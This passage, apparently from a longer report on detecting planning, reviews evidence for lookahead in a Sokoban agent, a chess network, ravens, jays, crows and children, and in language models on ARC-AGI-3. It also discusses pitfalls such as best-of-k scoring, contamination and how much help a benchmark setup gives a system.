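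In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a Sokoban agent of this kind. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, so the network must have partly worked out the routes itself.

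Researchers can decode a future move in this way even if the agent hasn't planned it. Suppose an agent follows the rule "keep walking until the corridor turns". If its network represents a long corridor, a probe can correctly predict that the agent will still be walking in the same direction five steps later. The agent doesn't need to have considered that step, because the probe has learned how the corridor's length relates to the agent's later moves.

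The network may also contain information about the future that it hardly uses. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by changing the network's activity so that a probe would make a different prediction, and checking whether the agent's behavior changed to match. The prediction scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how often a probe's predictions are correct with how many cases it detects.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | How often changing it changed the behavior to match |
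|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, but changing either representation had little effect on the agent's behavior. Only the directions of the boxes had a strong influence. Judging by prediction scores alone, a researcher would have credited the agent with several plans that barely affect its choices.

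### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues intervened on the network, changing its activity and observing the result, in 200 levels where the agent could reach the boxes by a short route or a long one. Normally it took the short route. They altered the activity for squares on the short route so that it represented "the agent will never step here", and marked the first square of the long route as the way to go. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time. Random changes of about the same size had this effect 27.8% of the time. In levels with a long and a short way to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

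The researchers had designed these simple levels for the purpose. On difficult ordinary levels, as the table shows, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box only about half the time. The agent often resisted when the new direction would have trapped the box. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an intervention as successful if at least one alternative direction worked without trapping the box. Once they stopped intervening, the agent usually found and followed a better plan. A simple stored instruction would probably not be so selective.

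Interventions show that a representation influences behavior, but not where the representation came from. An agent that had memorized a sequence of moves might also store the later moves in advance, and changing those stored moves would change its behavior. The agent is using lookahead only if it arrives at the sequence by working out what its actions would lead to.

Bush and colleagues found signs of this as the routes formed. The network extended them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate over 15 extra rounds of processing, which helps explain why the agent benefits from more time. The routes became decodable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from extra time.

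Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They identified parts of the network that store the future paths of the agent and the boxes. When they erased what these parts had stored from earlier steps, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the remaining parts reduced it by 10.5%.

The connections between the path-storing parts extend each path by one square in the appropriate direction, so they contain some of the information in a model of the game, namely where a box will be after a push. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another path can take over. When paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

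Most of this fits the definition of lookahead, because the network predicts where sequences of pushes will lead and drops those that fail. The evidence that it compares complete plans is weaker. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate estimate of how good each plan was and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. The agent seems to look ahead, but by a cruder method than a conventional search program uses.

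### Lookahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used similar methods in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* to study the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines its network with a search, but they turned the search off. The network alone is about as strong as the one Ruoss and colleagues trained. Like that network, it learned from the results of searches, which an earlier version of Leela had run.

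"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studied puzzles in which the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. If the network looks ahead, the square where the player's second move will land should already affect its choice of the first. For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered position in which the network no longer rated the original solution best. They then copied the network's activity for a single square from the altered position into the network while it was processing the original one.

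Copying the activity for the second move's landing square reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. The average reduction would lower that move's probability from 50% to 13%. The first move's landing square and the altered square also mattered, as expected. Of the other 61 squares, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle would typically have lowered the probability from 50% to only about 37%.

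The researchers also found a connection that often carries information from the second move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, removing this single connection, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the probability the network gave the correct move from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random connections.

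This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these positions, but Jenner and colleagues chose positions where lookahead was likely. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network could solve and a weaker one could not. They also followed only the best line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network does consider alternatives and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves. The way it looked ahead varied considerably between positions.

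A network that looks ahead can still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets" and argues that learned preferences can override its lookahead.

### Simple training, complex mechanism

The Sokoban agent learned to look ahead through trial and reward alone, the kind of training usually cited in lean explanations. Such training therefore doesn't show that an agent doesn't plan. Likewise, Ruoss and colleagues trained their chess network on the results of a search, but this doesn't show that the network searches.

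An agent's success can also come from both practice and lookahead. The Sokoban agent learned what a push does by practicing on hundreds of thousands of levels, and that knowledge is stored in its connections. If a new rule also let it pull boxes, it would probably use the rule poorly. That failure would show that its lookahead is narrow, but not that it has none. The same may be true of a language model whose skills don't carry over from one environment to another.

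The evidence from inside networks is still limited to a few systems. The Sokoban agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has only about 1.3 million parameters, and the chess network has 109 million. Both networks keep separate activations for each square of the board, so researchers had a good idea where to look for a future move. A language model has no such layout, and its plans, if it has any, could take many more forms.

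## First-trial and single-trial tests

When a raven picks the right tool on the tenth trial of a test, it may be because that tool earned it food on the first nine. Researchers pay special attention to the first trial because the test hasn't rewarded any choice yet. In a single-trial test, each subject gets only one trial of a problem, so all the responses come from first trials.

A correct first response can't result from learning during the test, but it can come from anything the subject brought to the test, such as training with the same tool, an instinct or a habit from daily life. A cue in the setup can also prompt the correct response on the first trial. How strongly a first trial supports planning therefore depends largely on what happened before it.

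### The case for single trials

In 2010 Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis proposed four criteria for tests of whether a subject can use a past event to prepare for a future one. Redshaw and Suddendorf (2013), in *Foresight beyond the very next event*, summarize them:

- Each subject gets a single trial, which prevents conditioning and requires memory of a specific event.
- The problem is new, so the subject can't have learned the answer already.
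- The subject makes its choice at a different time and place from the problem, so the sight of the problem can't prompt the answer.
- The researchers use problems of several kinds, so that success doesn't depend on one specialized skill.

A single trial prevents learning during the test, and a new problem limits what the subject could have learned beforehand. Success on a single trial of a familiar problem could therefore still be due to earlier learning.

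Redshaw and Suddendorf applied the criteria to 24 four-year-olds. In one task, a version of the keyhole test described earlier, a child used a square key to open a box and then found that the key didn't work on a second box with a triangular keyhole. Fifteen minutes later, in another room, the child chose one of six keys to put in a bucket that would go back to the first room when a five-minute sand-timer ran out. Half the children chose correctly in this task or a similar one about feeding a puppet, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. When they could choose immediately after seeing the problem, 92% were correct.

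None of the children had used the triangular key before, so past rewards from using it can't explain why they chose it. But four-year-olds have usually had plenty of practice matching shapes, so, as in the earlier version, a child could pick the right key without imagining the return trip. When the experimenter asked the children why they had chosen their item, a quarter mentioned its future use, and all of these children had chosen correctly. A third of the others had chosen correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. This suggests that some children were thinking ahead, although a child could have thought of the explanation only when asked.

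### The ravens' first trials

Kabadayi and Osvath analyzed the first trials of their raven experiment separately. Three of the five birds took part in both the tool and token conditions and two took part in only one, giving eight first trials. The ravens chose the stone or bottle cap in all eight and used it after the 15-minute delay in six. Four of the five birds succeeded in the first task they faced, before they had experienced any delay or seen the results of their choices. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that the behavior did not result from habit formation.

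That conclusion is sound for habits formed during the test. To see how the result bears on other explanations, suppose that the eight trials were independent and that each involved one choice among four items:

| How the ravens choose | Chance of one correct choice | Chance of eight out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 25% | 0.0015% |
| By lookahead, with occasional mistakes | 90% | 43% |
| By learned value | 97% | 78% |
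| By perfect lookahead | 100% | 100% |

Ravens choosing at random would get all eight right only about 15 times in a million, so the tested ravens were almost certainly not guessing. But ravens that had only learned to value the stone and the bottle cap would get all eight right about 78% of the time. A raven with perfect lookahead would be only about 1.3 times as likely to do so as one relying on learned value, and a planner that made mistakes 10% of the time would be less likely to do so than the raven relying on learned value.

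The 97% figure was calculated earlier for an item that had earned food on 15 training trials. The ravens had less practice than that with the stone and more with the bottle cap. The earlier figures of 62% for the stone after five training trials and 99% for the bottle cap give about a 14% chance of eight correct choices. Using the stone's figure after eight training trials instead raises that chance to about 50%. The first-trial result is therefore some evidence against a weak learned preference, but very little against a strong one.

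The trials were not really independent either, because three ravens contributed two trials each and may have learned something in one condition that helped in the other. Counting only each bird's very first trial leaves five correct choices out of five. Random choice would produce that result about one time in a thousand, and the 97% chooser would produce it 86% of the time.

*A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function* (Miller, Frohnwieser and colleagues, 2020) repeats another criticism of the raven study, that the birds had no prior reason to expect to use the items later. Before the first tool trial, each raven saw the apparatus with food inside but had no tool, then watched the experimenters take the apparatus away. An hour later, the raven was offered the tray of objects in a different place. A planner would have had little reason to expect the apparatus to return,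 but a bird that liked the stone would have taken it anyway. The first trial excludes learning within the test, but it is also when a planner knows least about what will happen next.

Kabadayi and Osvath also write that the ravens did better on their first trials than four-year-olds did in a comparable experiment by Redshaw and Suddendorf. The comparison is unfair to the children, because the ravens had already earned food with the correct object and the children had never used the correct key.

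### Breakfast for scrub-jays

California scrub-jays store food and come back for it later, and researchers have used this behavior to test whether the birds plan. In a 2007 study by Caroline Raby and colleagues, jays spent each of six mornings in one of two compartments. One compartment always had food for the first two hours and the other never did. The food was powdered, so the jays could eat it but not store it. On the sixth evening, the experimenters unexpectedly gave the jays whole pieces of food and let them into both compartments.

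*Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) reports that the jays stored about 16.3 items on average in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the other. In a second experiment, each compartment had offered a different food in the mornings. The jays preferred to store in each compartment the food it had lacked.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, explain why it mattered that jays in the breakfast experiment had only one chance to store food. In several earlier studies, jays had stored and recovered food repeatedly, so a jay that found a useful supply could have remembered what it had stored there and done the same next time. This would be learning from results, even with a long delay between action and reward. The jays in the breakfast experiment could not have learned this way because they had no earlier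 results to learn from.

The main lean explanation is that jays tend to store food where they haven't found that food before. Shettleworth suggested this, and Amodio and colleagues call it compensatory caching. It would spread each type of food widely, so a thief that raided one place or took one type would do less damage. Wild American crows provide some support for the idea. Researchers never saw them store walnuts near the trees the nuts came from, and the crows carried the nuts up to 2 kilometers away. A jay with this tendency would favor the compartment without breakfast on its first opportunity, without thinking about the next morning. A single trial can't rule out such an explanation, because the jay would have the tendency before the test began.

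Amodio and colleagues tried to distinguish planning from compensatory caching using nine Eurasian jays, three compartments and a more complicated schedule. Suppose a jay finds peanuts in one compartment on its first visit, macadamia nuts on its second and peanuts on its third. If it evens out past supplies, it should store macadamia nuts there, because it has found them less often. If it expects the foods to keep alternating, it should store peanuts, because macadamia nuts are due next. In two experiments, the jays' behavior was best described as spreading their stores evenly across the compartments, which matches neither prediction. The results therefore don't support compensatory caching, and they are only weak evidence that jays can't plan, because the schedule may have been too hard to follow after three visits to each compartment.

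*No evidence for future planning in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)* (2021) used the procedure from the scrub-jay research and found that Canada jays stored food where it was usually available, the opposite of what the scrub-jays had done. The study suggests re-evaluating "complex cognition" as an explanation of how jays store food. But compensatory caching explains the result no better, since it also predicts that birds will store more food where it is usually unavailable. Canada jays may simply prefer places where they have eaten.

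Canada jays are generally good at storing food. In *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin found that they chose trees that help preserve it, protected it from thieves and adjusted the nutrients they stored. Martin describes their failure as a failure to plan for shortages "on a short time scale". The jays depend on stored food to survive the winter, so a test about the next day's breakfast may not suit them. The scrub-jay result may also be less reliable than it looked, since it came from eight birds and had a p-value of 0.02.

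### Two tools with the same history

Miller and colleagues designed a single-trial test in which liking one tool more than another would not help. They tested 87 children aged three to five with two devices that released stickers, one of which needed a pencil and the other a paperclip. In an earlier session, the children had used both tools successfully and had about equal experience with each.

In the test, a child saw one of the devices with a sticker inside and waited in another area. The child then chose between the pencil and the paperclip, waited again and returned to the device. One wait lasted two minutes and the other five. The experimenter gave no spoken hint about returning. Each child had one trial with each device and chose from the same two tools both times, so a child who always took the pencil would score 1 out of 2.

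Three-year-olds averaged 1.10 out of 2, not significantly above chance. Four-year-olds averaged 1.50 and five-year-olds 1.48, both significantly above chance. The older children must have taken into account which device they had just seen. This is much better evidence than the ravens' first trials, where every bird could succeed by choosing the only object on the tray that had earned it a reward.

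Miller and colleagues say that the test problems were new compared with those in training, which "precludes learning". This claim is too strong, because the children had already used each tool with its device. The delay between choosing a tool and using it was new. A child who remembered the device and had learned that the pencil goes with the tube could choose correctly without imagining the return. Both tools had the same history, which rules out a simple preference but not a learned link between tool and device.

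### How much a few trials can show

Each subject has only one first trial, so if it is distracted or frightened, the experimenter can't repeat the trial under the same conditions. One of the five ravens was too wary of the tool apparatus to take part in that condition.

Small samples also leave the true success rate very uncertain. With eight correct choices out of eight, the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 63%. Six of the eight ravens went on to use the item, which gives an interval of about 35% to 97%.

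Researchers can get more data by testing more subjects. In Redshaw and Suddendorf's study, 24 children each made one choice among six items after the delay, and 12 chose correctly. If all the children had guessed, a result at least that good would occur only about once in 6,000 times. But a group result doesn't show what each child was doing. Every child might have had a 50% chance of choosing correctly, or 40% might have known the answer while the other 60% guessed. The expected group result is the same in both cases.

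Scores based on one or two trials also measure individual differences poorly. Miller and colleagues gave the children six other tests, covering self-control, mental flexibility, memory and vocabulary, and none correlated significantly with the planning score. The abilities may be unrelated, but each child's planning score could only be 0, 1 or 2, and lucky guesses would have made a modest relationship harder to detect.

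Adding subjects helps little when the explanations predict nearly the same result. Suppose a bird that plans always chooses correctly and a bird that chooses by learned value does so 97% of the time. Researchers would need to test about 99 birds of the second kind to have a 95% chance of seeing even one mistake. It is far more practical to change the choice so that the two explanations predict different results, as Miller and colleagues did by giving both tools the same history.

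### One attempt by a language model

An AI version of a first-trial test has to prevent the system from using anything it learned earlier in testing. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during a test, so success on one problem doesn't change them. But the model can use whatever is in its context, which is the text it has available when it answers. It may also be able to consult notes saved from earlier sessions. A strict test therefore has several conditions:

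| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| One attempt | Correcting an answer after feedback |
| A cleared context | Using earlier problems and results from the same session |
| No worked examples | Copying a method shown in the prompt |
| No stored memory | Using notes from earlier sessions |
| A problem written after training ended | Recalling the answer to that problem |

The last condition guards against contamination and must cover every stage of training, including later updates to the model. The planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues described earlier met most of these conditions, but their prompts included worked examples from other domains. These examples help less than solutions to the same kind of puzzle would, but they can still show a model how to approach the task.

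Even a test that meets all five conditions rules out fewer non-planning explanations than a first trial does for an animal with no relevant experience. Experimenters can control and count a hand-raised raven's practice with an object, such as the 35 trades each bird made with a bottle cap before its first token trial.

A language model's equivalent of those 35 trades is its training. The text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage, can include puzzles, textbook procedures and complete solutions, and developers may later have the model practice on similar problems. A new problem can therefore be the first of the session and still closely resemble problems from training. Allowing only a single attempt rules out learning during the session but not learning before it, which the most likely lean explanations involve.

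If a model has fixed weights and no stored memory, researchers can give it the same problem a thousand times, clearing the context before each attempt, and every attempt will be as free of learning from the test as the first. This solves the problem of having too few trials. But a model that relies on a memorized procedure will keep succeeding, as will an animal that has spotted a cue, so repeated successes may add little evidence of lookahead.

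### Counting the best of several attempts

Researchers often give a model several attempts at a problem and count it as solved if any of them succeeds. This is called best-of-k scoring, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This can make guessing look like planning. In the path-star task, a model that has learned only to look up the next edge has to guess which arm to follow from the start. Suppose it makes a fresh guess on every attempt and then follows the arm perfectly:

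| Number of arms | One attempt | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 10 | 10% | 41% | 65% |

With five arms and ten attempts, the model appears to solve 89% of the problems without using the goal to choose a path. Guessing helps much less when a problem requires many correct choices in a row. A random series of 20 choices between two options would be right only about once in a million attempts, so even 100 attempts would almost always fail.

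Best-of-k scoring also relies on something outside the model to recognize the successful answer. If a program checks ten plans and picks the one that works, the program has worked out where each plan leads. A model could instead write several plans in its reasoning, work out the result of each and submit the best one. That still counts as a single attempt, and it fits the definition of lookahead because the model compared the plans itself.

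Retries with feedback differ from first attempts because the model can learn from its mistakes. In the 8-puzzle study described earlier, extra attempts with feedback more than doubled GPT-5-Thinking's success rate. The higher rate measures how well it could solve the puzzles with help, so only the lower rate reflects first attempts.

Researchers can collect more data while keeping every run a first attempt by running a model many times, clearing its context before each run, and reporting the average success rate. A model that solves a problem in 30 of 100 runs would score 30%, whereas best-of-100 scoring would count the problem as solved. Averaging gives a fairer picture of a model that can plan but makes occasional mistakes. It doesn't help detect a memorized answer, which could succeed on every run.

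## Transfer to new combinations, rules and environments

A transfer test gives the subject combinations, rules or environments that were not in its training. A child might have to choose between two familiar tools that fit different machines when only one of the machines is still there, or an AI system might have to play a game without instructions. Non-planning explanations depend on experience that the subject can reuse, so researchers can test them by changing the task until that experience becomes useless or misleading.

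### Two rewarded objects

In most spoon tests, the correct object is the only one on offer that has earned the subject a reward. In a 2018 study of children, Katherine Dickerson, James Ainge and Amanda Seed added a second object that had also earned a reward. According to the University of St Andrews' *Are four-year-olds able to plan for the future?*, the children learned to operate two vending machines, one with a triangular token and the other with a square one. The experimenters then took the triangle machine away. Later, each child chose among a triangle, a square and a third shape.

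Most children aged five to seven took the square, which they could still use. Four-year-olds were just as likely to take the triangle as the square. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) notes that the children clearly remembered which problem they had seen, so they hadn't simply forgotten it. If the experimenters had offered only the square and some unfamiliar shapes, many of these four-year-olds would probably have passed.

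The four-year-olds whom Miller and colleagues tested did better, choosing correctly between two equally rewarded tools about 75% of the time. Children may only be starting to manage such choices at four, and small differences in procedure could then decide whether they succeed.

A child may choose the right token without having thought about using it. Dickerson and colleagues also recorded whether children used their token without prompting when they returned to the machine. Atance and colleagues report that children aged three to six did so 9% to 37% of the time, compared with 70% for seven-year-olds. Some of the younger children may have been waiting for permission.

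Atance and colleagues propose a test in which the child never sees the options laid out. The child would learn which boxes in one room hold a key, some glue and a ruler, and then find a locked box in a second room. The child would then go back to the first room, knowing they will soon return to the second, and the experimenter would watch whether the child fetches the key without being asked. The sight of the key could not prompt the child, although remembering the locked box could still bring a key to mind.

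### Crows with three tools

Boeckle and colleagues applied the same idea to animals in a study of crows. The team included researchers who had previously published rich interpretations of animal planning and others who had published lean ones. They registered the design before running the study.

The crows first learned to use three tools, each with its own apparatus. They pushed or pulled meat out of a tube with a stick, dropped a stone onto a collapsing platform, and put a hook into a slot in a food dispenser. Next they learned the order of events in a trial, using only the tube:

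1. The crow looked at the baited tube for one minute and then moved to the next compartment, where it couldn't see the tube.
2. Five minutes later, it could take one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a piece of food.
3. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the tube with whatever it had taken.

In half of these training trials, the tube held meat and the food on offer was a small piece of apple, which crows like less than meat, so the best choice was the stick. In the other half, the tube held the apple and the food on offer was meat, so the best choice was the meat.

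For the test, Boeckle and colleagues replaced the tube with either the platform or the dispenser, baited with meat. They offered the same five objects, with apple as the food. The crows had used both apparatuses before, but never in this sequence. Each crow had five trials with each apparatus.

Nine crows started the training. Three didn't learn to use the tools well enough, and two failed to learn the sequence with the tube. The other four took the test:

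| Crow | Correct in training on the sequence | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 17 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Triton | 18 of 21 | 7 of 10 |
| Uranus | 19 of 25 | 7 of 10 |
| Saturn | 19 of 23 | 3 of 10 |

A crow choosing at random among five objects would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of getting seven or more right. Boeckle and colleagues worried that the crows had learned to ignore the ball and the apple, which would leave only three real options. Even then, a guessing crow would have only about a 2% chance of getting at least seven right.

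The result is good evidence against a preference for the best-rewarded tool. The stick had earned the crows the most food in the training sequence, and a crow that always took it would have scored zero. A crow that always took the stone or always took the hook would have scored five, so a fixed preference for either can't explain a score of seven or nine.

### What the crows could have learned

A learned link between each apparatus and its tool could have been enough for success, as in the pencil-and-paperclip test with children. Seeing the platform could have reminded the crow of the stone, and if that memory lasted five minutes, the crow would pick the stone without thinking about the later return.

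Boeckle and colleagues accept that they can't completely rule out associative learning, but they consider it unlikely because of the delays and because training and testing used different apparatuses. The change of apparatus is weaker evidence than it seems, since the crows had practiced all three pairings of tool and apparatus before the test. What was new was that they had to apply two of those pairings across the delays.

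Training on the sequence was meant to teach the crows to pay attention to the apparatus, but they could have passed that stage without doing so. A crow that liked meat best, the stick second and apple third would have chosen correctly in both kinds of training trial, taking the stick when apple was on offer and the meat when meat was on offer, whatever was in the tube. In the test, this ranking would have led the crow to take the stick every time, so the three successful crows must have been using something else.

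The order of the test trials allows another explanation. Boeckle and colleagues alternated between the platform and the dispenser, so the correct tool alternated too. Suppose a crow chose between the stone and the hook, switched after a reward and repeated its choice after a failure. It would get all ten trials right if its first choice was correct, and nine if it was wrong, because the repeated tool would work on the second trial. The crows had some experience of switching, because their training had alternated between trials that rewarded taking the stick and trials that rewarded taking the meat. There is no evidence in the published scores that they followed this rule, but a random trial order would have ruled out this explanation.

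Boeckle and colleagues suggest a control in which the crow sees the experimenter remove or destroy the apparatus before choosing between the tool and the apple. A crow that takes the tool because it expects to use it should then prefer the apple, while one that follows a remembered link should still take the tool. Dickerson and colleagues had already used a similar control with the triangle machine, and it was the one four-year-olds got wrong.

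The removal control would work only if the crows understood that the apparatus wouldn't come back. In every ordinary trial, the apparatus also went out of sight and later became available again, so a crow that watched someone carry it off might still expect it to return. A crow might also have taken the tool in the control because it didn't want the apple. Crows in an earlier study had preferred apple to tools, but the ones in this study ate apple every day and didn't choose it in the tests.

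The title of a formal comment on the study, de Mahy, Esteve and Santariello's *New test, old problems* (2021), reflects the view that the new design still had the difficulties of earlier ones. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues replied in *New Caledonian crows' planning behaviour* (2021) that the criticism ignored key parts of the cognitive process the task requires. A crow has to remember the apparatus, resist the food and carry the tool through the second delay, but it could do all of this with a good memory and learned associations, so the task's complexity alone doesn't favor lookahead. The removal control would be more helpful because the two explanations predict different choices there.

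### Problems with hidden stages

Before the spoon test, the same group of crows had taken part in the study by Gruber and colleagues mentioned earlier. It used a metatool task, in which a crow had to use one tool to get another, with each stage of the problem out of sight of the others.

In an experiment by Gruber and colleagues, a crow started at a wooden screen with three large compartments, each hidden from the others. In one version, the crow began with a stick. One compartment had a stone in a tube, another had a second stick in a tube, and the third had meat in a platform apparatus. The crow had to use its stick to get the stone, then drop the stone onto the platform to release the meat. Getting the second stick didn't help. In the reverse version, the crow needed a stone to get a stick.

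Eleven crows tried the stick version first. Four got at least 16 of the first 20 trials right, and another four eventually reached that standard. The crows found the stone version harder.

A second experiment mixed these problems with trials that offered a shortcut. In the shortcut trials, the crow began with a stone it could drop directly onto the platform with the meat, and the other two compartments held useless sticks. Gruber and colleagues reasoned that a crow with no idea of the final goal would go for a stick. Four of eight crows learned to handle all three kinds of problem, after 25 to 69 trials.

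In the third experiment, both intermediate compartments held the same tool, but in different apparatuses. A crow with a stick could extract a stone from a tube but not from a platform, so it now had to remember where each apparatus was. The three crows tested got 18, 17 and 16 of 20 trials right in the stick version, but none reached the same standard in the first 20 trials of the stone version.

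Gruber and colleagues concluded that they had found the first conclusive evidence that birds can plan several moves ahead with tools. In 2018, they had also stopped the crows from checking the compartments while holding a tool. A crow that looked at an apparatus without using it lost the trial, so the crows had to decide from memory where to go.

In *Sticks and stones* (2019), the psychologist Jennifer Vonk showed how learned rules could produce the same choices. In the first experiment, a crow only had to get whichever object differed from the one it was holding. This rule fails on the shortcut, where the crow could instead rely on a stronger link, because dropping a stone onto a platform with meat had directly earned it food and getting a stick never had. In the third experiment, the crow could remember that sticks work in tubes and stones work on platforms.

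These explanations fit the successes, but each experiment needs a somewhat different rule, and the crows would have to know when to use each one. Vonk also acknowledges that many crows failed and that many seemed to choose at random, which suggests that the task required more than simple association. The difference between the stick and stone versions doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides suggest that New Caledonian crows are better with sticks because they use them in the wild.

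Vonk predicted that the crows would probably fail if they had to choose which tool to take to the second stage, but there is some evidence against this. In early training for the metatool study, the crows learned to choose between two tools for an apparatus they couldn't see, after an average of eight errors. Three of the four crows in the later spoon test also chose appropriate tools, with much longer delays. Neither task combined this choice with a sequence of tools, though, so neither tested Vonk's exact prediction.

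The spoon test was also less novel for the crows because, in the metatool study, they had already carried stones to a platform they couldn't see. They had no such experience with the hook and the dispenser in that study, so a separate score for the first hook trial would be more informative than the total.

### Degrees of novelty for an AI system

With AI systems, researchers can change almost any part of a task and leave the rest alone. The box-pushing puzzle Sokoban shows how different these changes can be:

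| What is new | Example | What the system may still be able to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A new level | Any procedure or policy that works across levels |
| Names | Random words for boxes, walls and moves | The same procedures, if it recognizes the puzzle |
| Combination | Ice and locked doors, familiar from separate games, appear together | Its responses to ice and to doors |
| Transition | A passage on a familiar level now works in only one direction | Its knowledge of the rest of the level |
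| Rules | Unfamiliar pieces whose behavior it has to discover | General methods of exploring and resemblances to other games |

The crow test belongs in the third row because each tool and apparatus was familiar but the sequence using those apparatuses was new. Obfuscation belongs in the second row and transition revaluation in the fourth.

A change lower in the table isn't always harder. A system that has played thousands of games might adjust easily to one new kind of piece but fail on a very large level that keeps the usual rules. Researchers also have to let the system discover the change before scoring its choices, for example by letting it try the one-way passage once.

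### Detours in New York

A system can fail even when the environment hasn't changed. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in New York City. Given a starting point and a destination, a model had to produce the turns one by one. The models nearly always chose turns the street map allowed and usually reached the destination.

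Vafa and colleagues then occasionally replaced a model's chosen turn with a different legal one. A driver with a good map could easily find another route from the new position. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A 40-turn route would have about a 33% chance of at least one detour, so a drop of that size suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail.

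The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the models' directions, and the result included streets that don't exist and connections that would have required flyovers. A model trained on random routes handled detours better than one trained on efficient routes, probably because its training data included more unusual locations.

These were fairly small models trained only on sequences of turns, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a large model can do in 2026. It still clearly shows that success on new trips can be misleading. The models did very well on new test trips, but their knowledge of the city was too inconsistent to support a small change of route.

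### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, tests AI systems on unfamiliar rules. The games are simple and turn-based, and the player gets no instructions or description of the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, building a model that predicts what will happen, working out the goal, and planning a way to reach it. The games are supposed to require only basic ideas, such as objects and space, and people can solve all of them.

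By December 2026, the best AI systems could solve them too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter, which lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Scores were much lower with the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward:

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
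|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard setup, 81.2%.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, whereas a system that learns by trial and error usually needs many actions to find out what works. ARC Prize observed that the model turned the unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the situation and planning actions. A model is looking ahead if it writes down rules, uses them to predict what several moves will do and then makes those moves. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but here it fits well with the small number of actions.

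Practice is the most plausible remaining lean explanation. A model trained on many invented games that come without instructions could learn a good general policy for exploring them. Such a policy might include trying each control once, looking for what changed, and moving toward any object that resembles a goal. It would help with unfamiliar rules, but it would help less with levels that require a particular long sequence of moves, unless the model could also predict where the moves led.

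### How much help a system should get

The large gap between the two setups has caused a dispute over which one to believe. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official setup had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and summarize long conversations so they would fit in its context. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

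ARC Prize uses the standard setup so that it can compare models from different companies under the same conditions. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but OpenAI has the better argument if the question is whether a model can plan. If a model works out how a game behaves and then loses most of that reasoning, it has to repeat much of the work on the next move. The one-move-at-a-time version of the 8-puzzle had the same problem.

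The scores at different reasoning efforts support this interpretation. With the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% at medium effort and 98.6% at the maximum. In the standard setup, the model may have needed much of the extra reasoning to recover what it had lost between moves.

Other agent systems add more than memory. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for a system built around Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30% by itself, and credited the improvement to the design of the whole system. As with best-of-k scoring, some or all of the lookahead may take place in the surrounding software.

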